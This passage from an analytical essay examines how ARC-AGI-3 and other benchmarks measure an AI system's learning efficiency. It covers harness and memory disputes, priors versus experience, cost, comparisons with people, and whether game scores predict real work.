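| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |

The two November figures come from reviews by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Several of these models score close to 100% in setups their makers adapted to them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared such a score for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard setup. The fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7% on the standard setup, which is still a very large gain for two months.

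If OpenAI's estimate for people is roughly right, the last three models in the table do better than the average tester. The hidden games are harder than the public ones OpenAI used for its estimate, so the average person would probably score lower on them.

Models that do well on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can still do badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.6 solved 92.5% of the puzzles in the same month that it scored 7.8% on the games. In ARC Prize's results for November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Either the games require abilities that the puzzles don't, or these models had practised on puzzles and not on games.

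The very low scores at launch may have reflected trouble reading the grids as much as trouble learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote five public games, replacing the grids with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the hidden games, completed every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer moves than the model. The foundation denies that models have trouble reading the grid, because some of the same models could play certain games well once engineers had supplied a suitable strategy. However, a strategy that includes code for finding objects on the grid could make up for poor vision. The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from vision, because public games are easier than hidden ones and the text versions were not exact copies, since some of the original puzzles are about space.

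Claude Opus 5 made the first large jump in score. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model finished five public games that no model had beaten before. Anthropic did not explain the improvement, and The Decoder considered targeted training a plausible cause. If the model practised on similar games, part of its score reflects priors, which the count of moves doesn't include.

GPT-6 Astra's notes give a better idea of how a model learns a game. In one game, the player clicks on controls that rotate a hub and lengthen or shorten coloured parts. Astra invented a shorthand for this game. One note recorded the level, the rotation of the hub and the length of each part, and another listed which cell to click for each operation. A plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Astra had reduced a picture of 4,096 cells to a few symbols and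 rules, which it could use to predict the effect of a move.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, welcomed these notes as a vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, which he considers the key question. The notes are good evidence that Astra was modelling the game and not just trying moves, though they come from small games with fixed rules, where a few symbols can describe everything that matters.

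The foundation also reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Those figures come from the setup adapted to OpenAI's models, in which Astra scored 98.6%, not from the standard run at the same reasoning effort, in which it scored 62.7%. The score for a level is capped at 1.15, so an agent that uses half the human number of moves earns the same score as one that uses 7% fewer.

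Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even AI systems able to finish the games would need many more moves than people. It now finds that this is true of systems that rely on trial and error, but that the best models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. These models' scores therefore depend mainly on how many games they come to understand.

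## Where the measured system begins and ends

With the same parameters, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 99.9% in another. Chollet defines intelligence by comparing a system's skill with its priors and experience, so an examiner has to decide what belongs to the system and when its learning starts.

### Pretraining as inheritance or as schooling

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from **pretraining**, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. If an examiner tests the finished model on a new game, everything it learned in pretraining is a prior. The examiner could instead define the system as the untrained network together with its training procedure. That system starts with almost no knowledge, and the text it is trained on is experience.

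Suppose the shortest good solution to a game is 100 bits long. The finished model already has 60 of those bits and learns the other 40 by playing, without wasting any. The untrained network has only 2 of them. It learns slowly from text and has to see the same facts many times, so pretraining adds 600 bits to its experience before it plays.

| What counts as the system | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
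|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Untrained network that learns slowly from text | 0.02 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Untrained network that wastes nothing | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The generalization difficulty stays the same because a program that fits both the text and the practice levels would contain the same background knowledge as the finished model.

The first two rows describe the same model, first as a quick learner with a lot of prior knowledge and then as a slow learner that began with almost none. The third row shows that the score falls because of waste during pretraining, not merely because pretraining is counted as learning. An examiner who treats pretraining as a prior never counts that waste.

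The same choice can change the result of a real comparison. ARC Prize describes CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and colleagues that trains a neural network from scratch on only the puzzle it is trying to solve. With no pretraining or outside data, it solves about 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The best language models solve more than 95% of both. They are far ahead if pretraining counts as a prior that any contestant may bring. But if pretraining counts as experience, the language models needed a large part of the web while CompressARC had only a few examples, so CompressARC may be the more efficient learner on ARC-AGI-1.

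Pretraining resembles evolution in that it ends before the task begins and every copy of the model inherits the result. But its content is more like that of schooling. Pretraining text includes the rules of chess, guides to video games and programs for drawing ARC puzzles. The human genome, whose roughly three billion letters would fit in less than a gigabyte, does not encode the rules of chess. Training also adjusts the parameters that the model later uses to play, much as lessons change the brain a student later uses in an exam.

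A person's childhood raises the same problem. The adults who tested ARC-AGI-3 had spent decades handling objects, and most had presumably used screens and played some games. To be consistent, if pretraining counts as experience, those decades should too, and the fair comparison is between an untrained network and a newborn baby. The baby would probably learn language much more efficiently, since a child hears far fewer words than a large model reads, though a child also sees and touches things all day. If pretraining and those decades both count as priors, the fair comparison is between a trained model and an adult, and in its better setup GPT-6 Astra already uses fewer moves than the median adult.

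The ARC Prize Foundation in effect treats both a model's pretraining and a person's life before the test as priors. *ARC-AGI-3* compares a model without special preparation to a person visiting the testing centre for the first time. ARC Prize's testing policy limits what an outside team may spend on running its system but does not limit the computing used for pretraining.

The foundation also allows machines to learn what babies have from birth. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, one purpose of the public training puzzles is to let a system learn the Core Knowledge that the hidden puzzles require. Core Knowledge therefore counts as a fair prior however a system acquires it. This is reasonable for ideas such as "objects block each other", but a model can learn much more than Core Knowledge from the same training, including habits of reasoning that suit ARC puzzles.

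*ARC-AGI-3* argues that models, unlike people, reason well only in fields where their training supplied enough knowledge and a program can check the answers. If so, pretraining is closer to practice for particular tasks than to a general inheritance. But the paper overstates the contrast with people, because someone who has never studied law will also reason badly about contracts. More likely, models and people differ in how much knowledge they need before their reasoning becomes useful.

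### The dispute over memory

A **harness** is the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it refused to use harnesses for official scores because it held that a truly general system would not need task-specific outside help. But some software has to connect a model to a game, so the official setup was also a harness, though a very plain one.

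In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the hidden games, even though it had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. It found two causes in the official harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. One picture of a game has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 pictures at once.

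The woman with the espresso machine would have the same difficulty if she forgot why she had pulled each lever right after pulling it, and kept only a list of her actions with a few remarks. After about forty pulls, the earliest entries would start to disappear too.

OpenAI ran the 25 public games again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

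The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* shows how easily such a number can mislead. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the hidden games with the official harness, while Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's settings. One score can't be reliably converted into the other, because ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* says the public games are much easier, which fits Sol's official scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. ARC Prize's later testing policy says the public games are harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private ones. This problem doesn't affect Sol's rise from 13.3% to 38.3%, because both runs used the same games.

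The foundation first replied that it used one standard approach, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, Chollet then ruled out harnesses that were made for the test or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that were "not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that any customer could use. He admitted that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if the foundation clearly reported the settings and the cost.

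By September the foundation had adopted both approaches. In its "Standard" harness, a model relies on its own notes. Its "Provider Adapter" harness also uses memory features designed by the model's maker, including retained reasoning and compaction. The table includes the foundation's results and those from OpenAI's July experiment on public games.

| Model | Standard harness | With its maker's memory features |
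|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra come from Faisal's report on the 2026 results. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra are its best in each harness, at different reasoning settings. At the "high" setting, it scores 54.8% in one harness and 99.9% in the other, a wider gap than between its best scores.

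OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9% score as proof that the model had saturated the test. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to keep, so the summarized history probably accounts for most of that gain.

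Constantin's title goes too far. The adapter contains no rules, strategies or hints for the games. It gives the model back its own earlier work, and a weak model would gain little from remembering its bad guesses. The better conclusion is that the two harnesses measure different abilities. In the standard one, a model also has to judge which of its thoughts will matter later and write them down. ARC Prize believes a future general system should be able to do this. It is a real skill, but the people who set the human baseline didn't need it. They had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The adapter is therefore the closer match for a comparison with people.

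### Human design inside a harness

Memory features are general tools, but some harnesses contain ideas about how to play. In those cases, some of the intelligence behind a score may come from the people who wrote the software.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses with access to only three of the public games, then ran those harnesses on the whole public set. A team at Duke University built one that let a model write Python code to search the record of its own moves. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

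The foundation concludes that the success of such harnesses on games their designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen games. The BP35 result supports this, but the TR87 result doesn't. TR87 was also not one of the three games, so the Duke team could not have written its rules into the harness. The designers gave the model a good way to consult a long record, and the model used it to work out a game that was new to both. Neither could have scored 97.1% alone, so there is no correct way to divide the score between them.

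An examiner can still find out what kind of help a harness gives. If it works on games its designers never saw, they did not supply the answers. If the score falls sharply when a weaker model replaces the original, much of the score depended on the model. At the other extreme, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made. It would score the same with any model, or none, because all the intelligence behind the score came from those people.

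*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in between. Its harness, Schema, has a model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The same parameters had scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using more reasoning, and kept the better result, which accounts for some of the increase. They could also study the public games while designing the harness. Even so, most of the difference probably comes from the method, which people supplied.

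Two months later, GPT-6 Astra used much the same method without anyone building it into the harness. ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code and watched it write its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. When a model uses this method on its own, it deserves more of the credit, although its training may have included many examples of people doing the same. ARC Prize treats such scores as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because human testers couldn't run code.

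Competition scores openly combine the work of a team and its system. Faisal reports that the company Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system it had built for these games. A contest for engineers should reward that combined achievement.

### What a run costs

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost and describes true intelligence as solving problems with minimal resources. This goes further than Chollet's formula and the ARC-AGI-3 score, which both leave out the computing used.

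GPT-6 Astra's adapter run scored 99.9% and cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while its best standard run scored lower and cost $26,098. Usually, a higher score costs more. ARC Prize (2025) reports that, at the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $2.20 each, while Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro, solved 54% at $30 each.

How these costs compare with a person's also depends on where the boundary is drawn. At the testers' rate of success on the public games, ARC Prize paid them roughly $35 for each finished game, a tenth of Astra's price, but most of that money paid for people's time. The foundation also estimates that a brain, running at 20 watts, would use less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game. That makes Astra look about half a million times as expensive, but the comparison is unfair to the model because the price of a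 run also covers chips, buildings and profit. Neither comparison includes the cost of training the model or raising the person.

A system's running cost can also be low because someone did the work earlier. AlexNot costs almost nothing to run partly because Case and Danger spent their own time writing its pattern-matchers.

If two systems gain the same skill from the same experience and one uses a hundred times as many resources, Chollet's formula rates them equally, but Wang would have reason to rate the more efficient one higher.

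How a system spends the money also matters. A system that makes thousands of blind attempts replaces understanding with search, while one that thinks longer about a single attempt may not. The number of calculations would be a better measure than the price, but the foundation bases its costs on retail prices.

ARC Prize doesn't apply its cost limit consistently. Its testing policy caps a run on the semi-private games at $10,000, but each of the twelve published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost more than $17,000. If it had enforced the cap, GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model of September 2026, would have had no official score.

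### The bare model and the deployed system

Testing every model in one plain harness makes it more likely that differences between scores come from the models. A plain harness also keeps out most human ingenuity and makes a model's weaknesses easier to see. Someone who wants to know whether the models themselves are becoming more general needs to use the same setup for each one.

The case for testing a system as its maker deploys it is that people use it in that form. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning from step to step, so a harness that discards it tests them under conditions unlike their training or normal use. Using the same harness for every system can therefore put some at a disadvantage. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the foundation tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it did, part of Opus 5's lead over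 Sol in July came from the interface.

The choice can also affect which model appears to be ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness, with 79% in Mowshowitz's review and 81.2% in Faisal's report, while GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score with the adapter. An employer choosing between them should look at results with each maker's own features, while the standard results are better suited to a researcher studying what a model can do with very little support.

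No model can be tested completely bare, because every test needs a prompt, a format for the pictures and some rule about memory. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a commercial model may also use tools behind its interface, where the examiner can't see them. It expects good ideas from harnesses to move behind the interface too. Writing out a chain of reasoning, for example, began as part of a harness that outside researchers wrapped around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

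Chollet's distinction between general features and ones made for the test handles this better than drawing the line at the company's interface. It also fits developer-aware generalization, since a memory feature designed for office work was not based on the hidden games. But the distinction will be hard to apply to ideas that are developed on the test and later used elsewhere. Alexis Fox, who helped build the Duke harness, and several co-authors won first place in the 2026 paper competition with a method that lets a model use code to search its complete history. If a company adds that method to its products next year, every customer will be able to use it, even though its inventors developed it on ARC-AGI-3.

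## Other tests of learning in new environments

In 2010 and 2011, long before ARC-AGI, two groups built tests from the universal intelligence formula, using computer-generated environments. More recent tests use games that people enjoy, repeated play of one long game, or ordinary tasks rated by the abilities they require. Some of these tests mainly reward fast learning, while others mainly reward a high level of skill, however the system acquired it.

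### A test that adjusts to its subject

The formula covers infinitely many environments and sets no time limit, so a tester has to decide how many environments to use, how hard they should be and how long each should last. Fixed settings will suit some subjects better than others. For example, one second gives a fast program plenty of time but a person almost none. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an **anytime test**, which adjusts all three settings as it runs. An examiner can stop it at any time and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

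The test starts with the simplest environments and allows one microsecond for each. After every environment, it updates the complexity $\xi$ and the time $\tau$:

$$\xi \leftarrow \xi\left(1 + \frac{r}{2}\right), \qquad \tau \leftarrow 1.5\,\tau$$

where $r$ is the subject's average reward in that environment, between −1 and 1. Success makes the next environment more complex, and failure makes it simpler. The time always grows by half. A person can do nothing in a microsecond, but the first 35 environments take less than three seconds altogether, and the next one lasts about a second and a half. No environment appears twice, so memorizing answers doesn't help. The measure of complexity also counts running time, which allows a program to calculate it.

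Legg and Hutter's rewards are never negative, so even random actions earn something. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use only "balanced" environments, in which an agent that acts at random can expect a total of zero. An agent that gets lucky early could still protect its average by not acting, so their scoring counts fewer of its rewards the longer it waits.

The final score is the average reward over all the environments. Under the update rule, a subject that fails on purpose to return to easy environments loses much of the reward it gains there. Suppose a subject earns the maximum reward of 1 at complexity 10, which raises the complexity to 15. To get back to 10, it has to score −2/3 in the next environment. A subject that keeps alternating this way averages only about 0.17. Because complexity rises and falls with reward, the average also roughly indicates the level of complexity the subject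 reached.

Speed matters most if the examiner stops the test early. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe predicted that only an extremely fast agent could score above zero within microseconds, and that a person would score above zero after several minutes. They had not yet run the test on anyone.

### Random programs as environments

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduced the **Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient**, which estimates universal intelligence by using a sample of random computer programs as environments. A computer writes each program by picking random symbols from a tiny programming language called BF until it picks the one that ends the program. Each additional symbol makes a particular program less likely, so simple environments come up more often, as the formula requires. The score is a plain average of the rewards, with no need to calculate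 algorithmic complexity. Legg and Veness ran each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that random actions would score zero. They discarded programs that ran for too long.

They compared several agents, and with 100,000 cycles per program, the agents ranked as they expected. An agent that chose actions at random came last. Just above it was an agent that usually repeats whichever action has worked best so far. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation, ranked higher still. MC-AIXI, a program that approximates Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, came first.

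MC-AIXI ranked lower in shorter runs, while the other agents kept their order. It builds a more complicated model of its environment, which takes longer to learn but eventually leads to more reward. The number of cycles therefore determines how much weight the test gives to quick learning relative to final skill.

The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or the order in which the program delivered rewards and observations. This is some evidence that the ranking may not depend much on the choice of reference machine, although all the variants used the same language. It is unclear whether people could take such a test. Almost 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, and the shortest produced dull environments. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the environments looked incomprehensible even to Legg and Veness.

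### People against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave people and a machine the same test, a simplified version of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's that did not adjust its difficulty. The player moves between cells, with three to nine cells depending on the environment. Two characters, Good and Evil, move through the same cells in a repeating pattern. Good leaves positive rewards and Evil leaves negative ones. The player can see every cell but has to find out which character is which, and does best by predicting where Good will go next.

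Twenty students and staff from a university department each played seven environments, making 350 moves in total. Q-learning played the same environments for the same number of moves. The tests differed only in the display, which showed people coloured squares and neutral symbols because a symbol such as a skull for Evil would have given them a hint.

People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, but the difference was not significant. Twenty people are too few to reveal a small difference, though the result makes a large human advantage unlikely. Both people and Q-learning did worse in more complex environments.

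Insa-Cabrera and his colleagues didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded from its score that the test was not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. They blamed the test's method of choosing environments, which favours simple programs and so produces many short patterns and few chances to build on earlier knowledge, deal with others or affect how the environment behaves. Legg and Veness similarly suspected that algorithms are better suited than people to simple random patterns.

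A fixed rule could also earn much of the available reward. In *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, Insa Cabrera (2011) ran several agents for 10,000 moves in an environment with eight cells. Q-learning's score slowly approached 0.625. An agent that knew which character was Good and stepped onto its cell whenever it could scored nearly 0.5 without learning anything. Even an agent that could see Good's next move reached only about 0.83.

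Unlike the people, Q-learning had also practiced in similar environments. Before the comparison, the researchers tried 400 combinations of its two settings, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 moves, for a total of four billion moves. Q-learning kept only two numbers from this practice, but in Chollet's terms those numbers are priors supplied by its developers.

A measure that ranks people level with Q-learning is far from what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. The researchers rejected their own test for this reason, although they had built it to avoid a human point of view. This supports Chollet's claim that people can't judge such a test without a human frame of reference. A defender of the formula could still accept the result, since Legg and Hutter had thought that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

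### Games made for people

One response is to keep using many environments but choose ones that suit people. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) had already pointed out that the formula still defines a measure of intelligence with a smaller set of environments.

In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues, including Chollet, propose testing AI on newly invented games. In a **novel game**, the rules, the goal or the properties of objects are hidden at first or change during play. New levels or colours don't make a familiar game novel. An average person should be able to learn each game, and the collection should require many kinds of knowledge, including an understanding of other players. A game stops being novel once systems have practised it, so the researchers want a process that keeps producing new ones, for example by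 changing the rules of existing games or combining two of them.

They suggest measuring how well a system plays after a fixed number of attempts, or how many attempts it needs to match an average person. They also recommend watching how it explores. In an earlier experiment they describe, people went straight to the places that would help them understand a game, while a standard neural-network learner wandered almost everywhere.

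AutumnBench separates learning about a world from pursuing a goal in it. The player first explores a small grid world with no goal or reward. In one such world, adding a grey block makes a balloon sink. The player then has to fill in a missing part of a scene, spot an event that breaks the rules, and plan a way to reach a given state. An examiner can therefore see whether a player understood the world but planned badly, which the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't show.

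Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) put part of the proposal into practice in *AI GameStore*. They began with thousands of popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, and kept only those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. After further selection, a language model rebuilt 100 of them as short browser games, and people tried them and asked for corrections. Ten of the rebuilt games are public and the other 90 are private.

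Each of 106 people played ten games, with two minutes per game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had the same amount of game time, but the game paused every second while they computed their next moves. The best model scored 8.5 on a scale that set the median person's score at 100. The models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games.

The average is low partly because Ying and colleagues used a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so a few failures pull it down sharply. A model that matched the median person on two-thirds of the games and got the minimum score of 1 on the rest would have a geometric mean of about 22, compared with an ordinary average of 67. But even on the games where the models made progress, they usually reached only 10% to 30% of the human level.

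Two minutes is short enough to favour fast learners, but it also favours anyone who has played a similar game on a phone. Players receive a description of each game before they start. The score therefore reflects both how fast players learn and the skill they already had.

By October 2026, models could do much better on the public games. *VISTA* (Han, Hu et al., 2026) describes a harness that stores every picture from a game and lets the model look back at any of them or zoom in. With this help, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the human median on the ten public games, but it did much worse with a minimal harness. The result is weaker evidence of how models would do on the 90 private games. The public games came out before the model, so Han and colleagues can't rule out that its training data included them.

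Other collections use existing games without rebuilding them. *PlaySuite* (2026) draws on a large number of open-source games and counts the milestones a system reaches, which measures its progress but not its efficiency. *Game2Player* (2026) introduces PlayerBench, on which the strongest commercial models make about 60% of the possible progress. In the same paper, a model with nine billion parameters gained more than 20 points on a separate test, GameWorld, after training on recorded play that included none of GameWorld's games. A good score on an unfamiliar game may therefore come partly from long practice on other games.

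### Getting better with practice

Nearly all these tests let a model learn **in context**, meaning from the text and pictures it receives during the session, while its parameters stay fixed. They rarely measure whether it keeps improving over many hours, as people do when they take up a difficult hobby.

The research group Epoch AI uses the board game Earthborne Rangers to test how well AI models learn in a new environment. People need two to four hours to play the part that the test covers, and may need dozens of plays to master it. The models receive the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map, so they mainly have to learn strategy. In the default setup, they play ten times and try to score as highly as possible in the last two. Epoch encourages them to take notes and learn from their mistakes.

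Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 plays and stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has found that leading models do better than the median person on average, and occasionally as well as the top people.

That is a large gain in skill, but it doesn't prove that the models now learn from practice. A model that plays well from the start and never improves gets the same score as one that starts badly and catches up by the ninth play. An examiner has to compare early plays with late ones to tell the two apart.

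### Rating tasks by the abilities they require

The tests described so far measure how a system copes with new tasks by giving it some. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead tries to predict how a system will do on them. The method rates each task on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning and spatial navigation as well as several kinds of knowledge. According to *Scales++* (2025), a language model rates the tasks using a detailed description of each level from 0 to 5.

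A system's results on many rated tasks then give its level on each scale. For example, if a model solved nearly every task that needs level 2 spatial reasoning, half of those that need level 3, and almost none that need level 4, its spatial ability would be about 3. Researchers could then predict, without running the model, that it would probably fail a new task that needs level 4. The levels don't depend on how a particular group of people performed, so they can extend beyond human ability. According to the paper, a predictor based on these ratings works well even for tasks and benchmarks that are new to it.

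AI GameStore uses a similar method to explain why models fail. Three people rated every game on seven abilities. The models were weakest at games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves. They came close to the human level only when a game relied heavily on a single ability.

Such ratings describe the task but not the system's history with it. Suppose two puzzles need the same level of reasoning, but one has appeared thousands of times in a model's training data. The model will probably solve the familiar one more often, and its successes will raise its estimated ability. Predictions based on that estimate will be too optimistic for unfamiliar tasks. The method measures the ability a system already has, and only one of its 18 scales covers learning and abstraction.

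### Speed, skill and agreement with ARC-AGI

| Test | What it samples | What it holds constant | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime test | Generated environments of varying difficulty | The rules for changing difficulty and time | Both, but mainly speed if the test is short |
| Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient | Random programs | Number of cycles | Both, but mainly final skill if runs are long |
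| People against Q-learning | Small worlds with repeating patterns | Number of moves | Both |
| AI GameStore | Popular games, rebuilt | Two minutes of game time | Both, as well as earlier skill |
| PlaySuite | Open-source games | The way of counting milestones | Skill reached |
| Earthborne Rangers | Repeated plays of one game | Number of plays | Final skill |
| General Scales | Tasks from existing benchmarks | Descriptions of each level | Skill already held |

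ARC-AGI-3 also rewards speed of learning and final skill. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of research on games, describes it as a more direct test of learning unfamiliar rules than the other collections it reviews.

Progress on these tests in 2026 broadly matched progress on ARC-AGI-3. Leading models did very badly on both AI GameStore and ARC-AGI-3 early in the year. The harness that took GPT-5.6 Sol past the human median on AI GameStore's public games also raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games to 99%. GPT-6 Astra brought a large improvement on ARC-AGI-3, and the better results on Earthborne Rangers began with its release. ARC-AGI-2 scores predicted performance on these tests less well. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved more than a third of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by the end of 2025, but scored less than a tenth of the human median on AI GameStore.

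PlayerBench results differ more clearly from those on ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026 the best models made about 60% progress on PlayerBench, while some models scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with their makers' memory features. One reason may be that the images in ordinary video games are harder to make out. When Han and colleagues redrew ARC-AGI-3's public games in three dimensions without changing the rules, Sol's score fell from 99% to 84%.

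The tests' results differ most on how machines compare with people. Q-learning equalled people in a 2011 test, yet far more capable language models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. The way the environments were chosen probably explains much of this difference. ARC-AGI-3 includes only games that at least two testers finished, and AI GameStore includes only games that many people liked. Nobody checked whether people could make sense of the patterns in the 2011 test.

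## What a high score shows about a general system

Anyone who concludes from a high ARC-AGI-3 score that a system is generally intelligent relies on three premises:

1. The games fairly represent the tasks over which we want to measure intelligence.
2. A system can do well in them only by learning efficiently.
3. A system that learns efficiently in the games will also learn efficiently elsewhere.

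ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. That covers pushing coloured blocks into gaps, but also nursing, plumbing and contract law.

### From 55 games to everything people can learn

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the 55 semi-private games with its maker's memory features, which means it finished every level of every game. If these games are a random sample of what the foundation's designers produce, Astra probably falls short on fewer than 5.3% of such games, because a model that fell short on 5.3% would have only a 5% chance of perfect scores on all 55.

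No similar calculation is possible for plumbing, because the designers could never have picked a plumbing task. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The games are also short enough that a person should be able to finish one in about 20 minutes.

A narrow test can still be informative. IQ test puzzles help predict how well a child will do at school, even though few lessons involve such puzzles. This works because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Machines don't have to follow this pattern, as Deep Blue showed. Before drawing conclusions about plumbing from the games, we would need evidence that machines that learn well in games also learn well in other fields.

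### Practice before the test

A model can score well without learning efficiently if it has trained enough on similar tasks, as the foundation believes happened with its grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 makes such training less useful, but a high score could still come from it.

A test of office work suggests how much familiar tasks can inflate a model's score. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations, and some of the tasks are public. Mercor, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, extended GDPval with tasks it keeps hidden.

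| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every score fell by 13 to 27 points on the extended version, perhaps because the new tasks are harder. But Fable 5 rose from last place on the public version to first on the extended one, and greater difficulty alone doesn't easily explain that change. A plausible reason is that the other models had been trained more on tasks like the public ones.

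### Game scores beside real work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do freelance work well enough for a paying client. According to The Decoder, it consists of 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and web apps. An agent gets the client's brief and files, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and up to 24 hours. Human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

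When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Remote Labor Index |
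|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 41.3% |

The three models rank in the same order on both tests. But AI scores rose on nearly every measure during 2026, so a shared ranking of three models released months apart is weak evidence that ability in games predicts ability at work.

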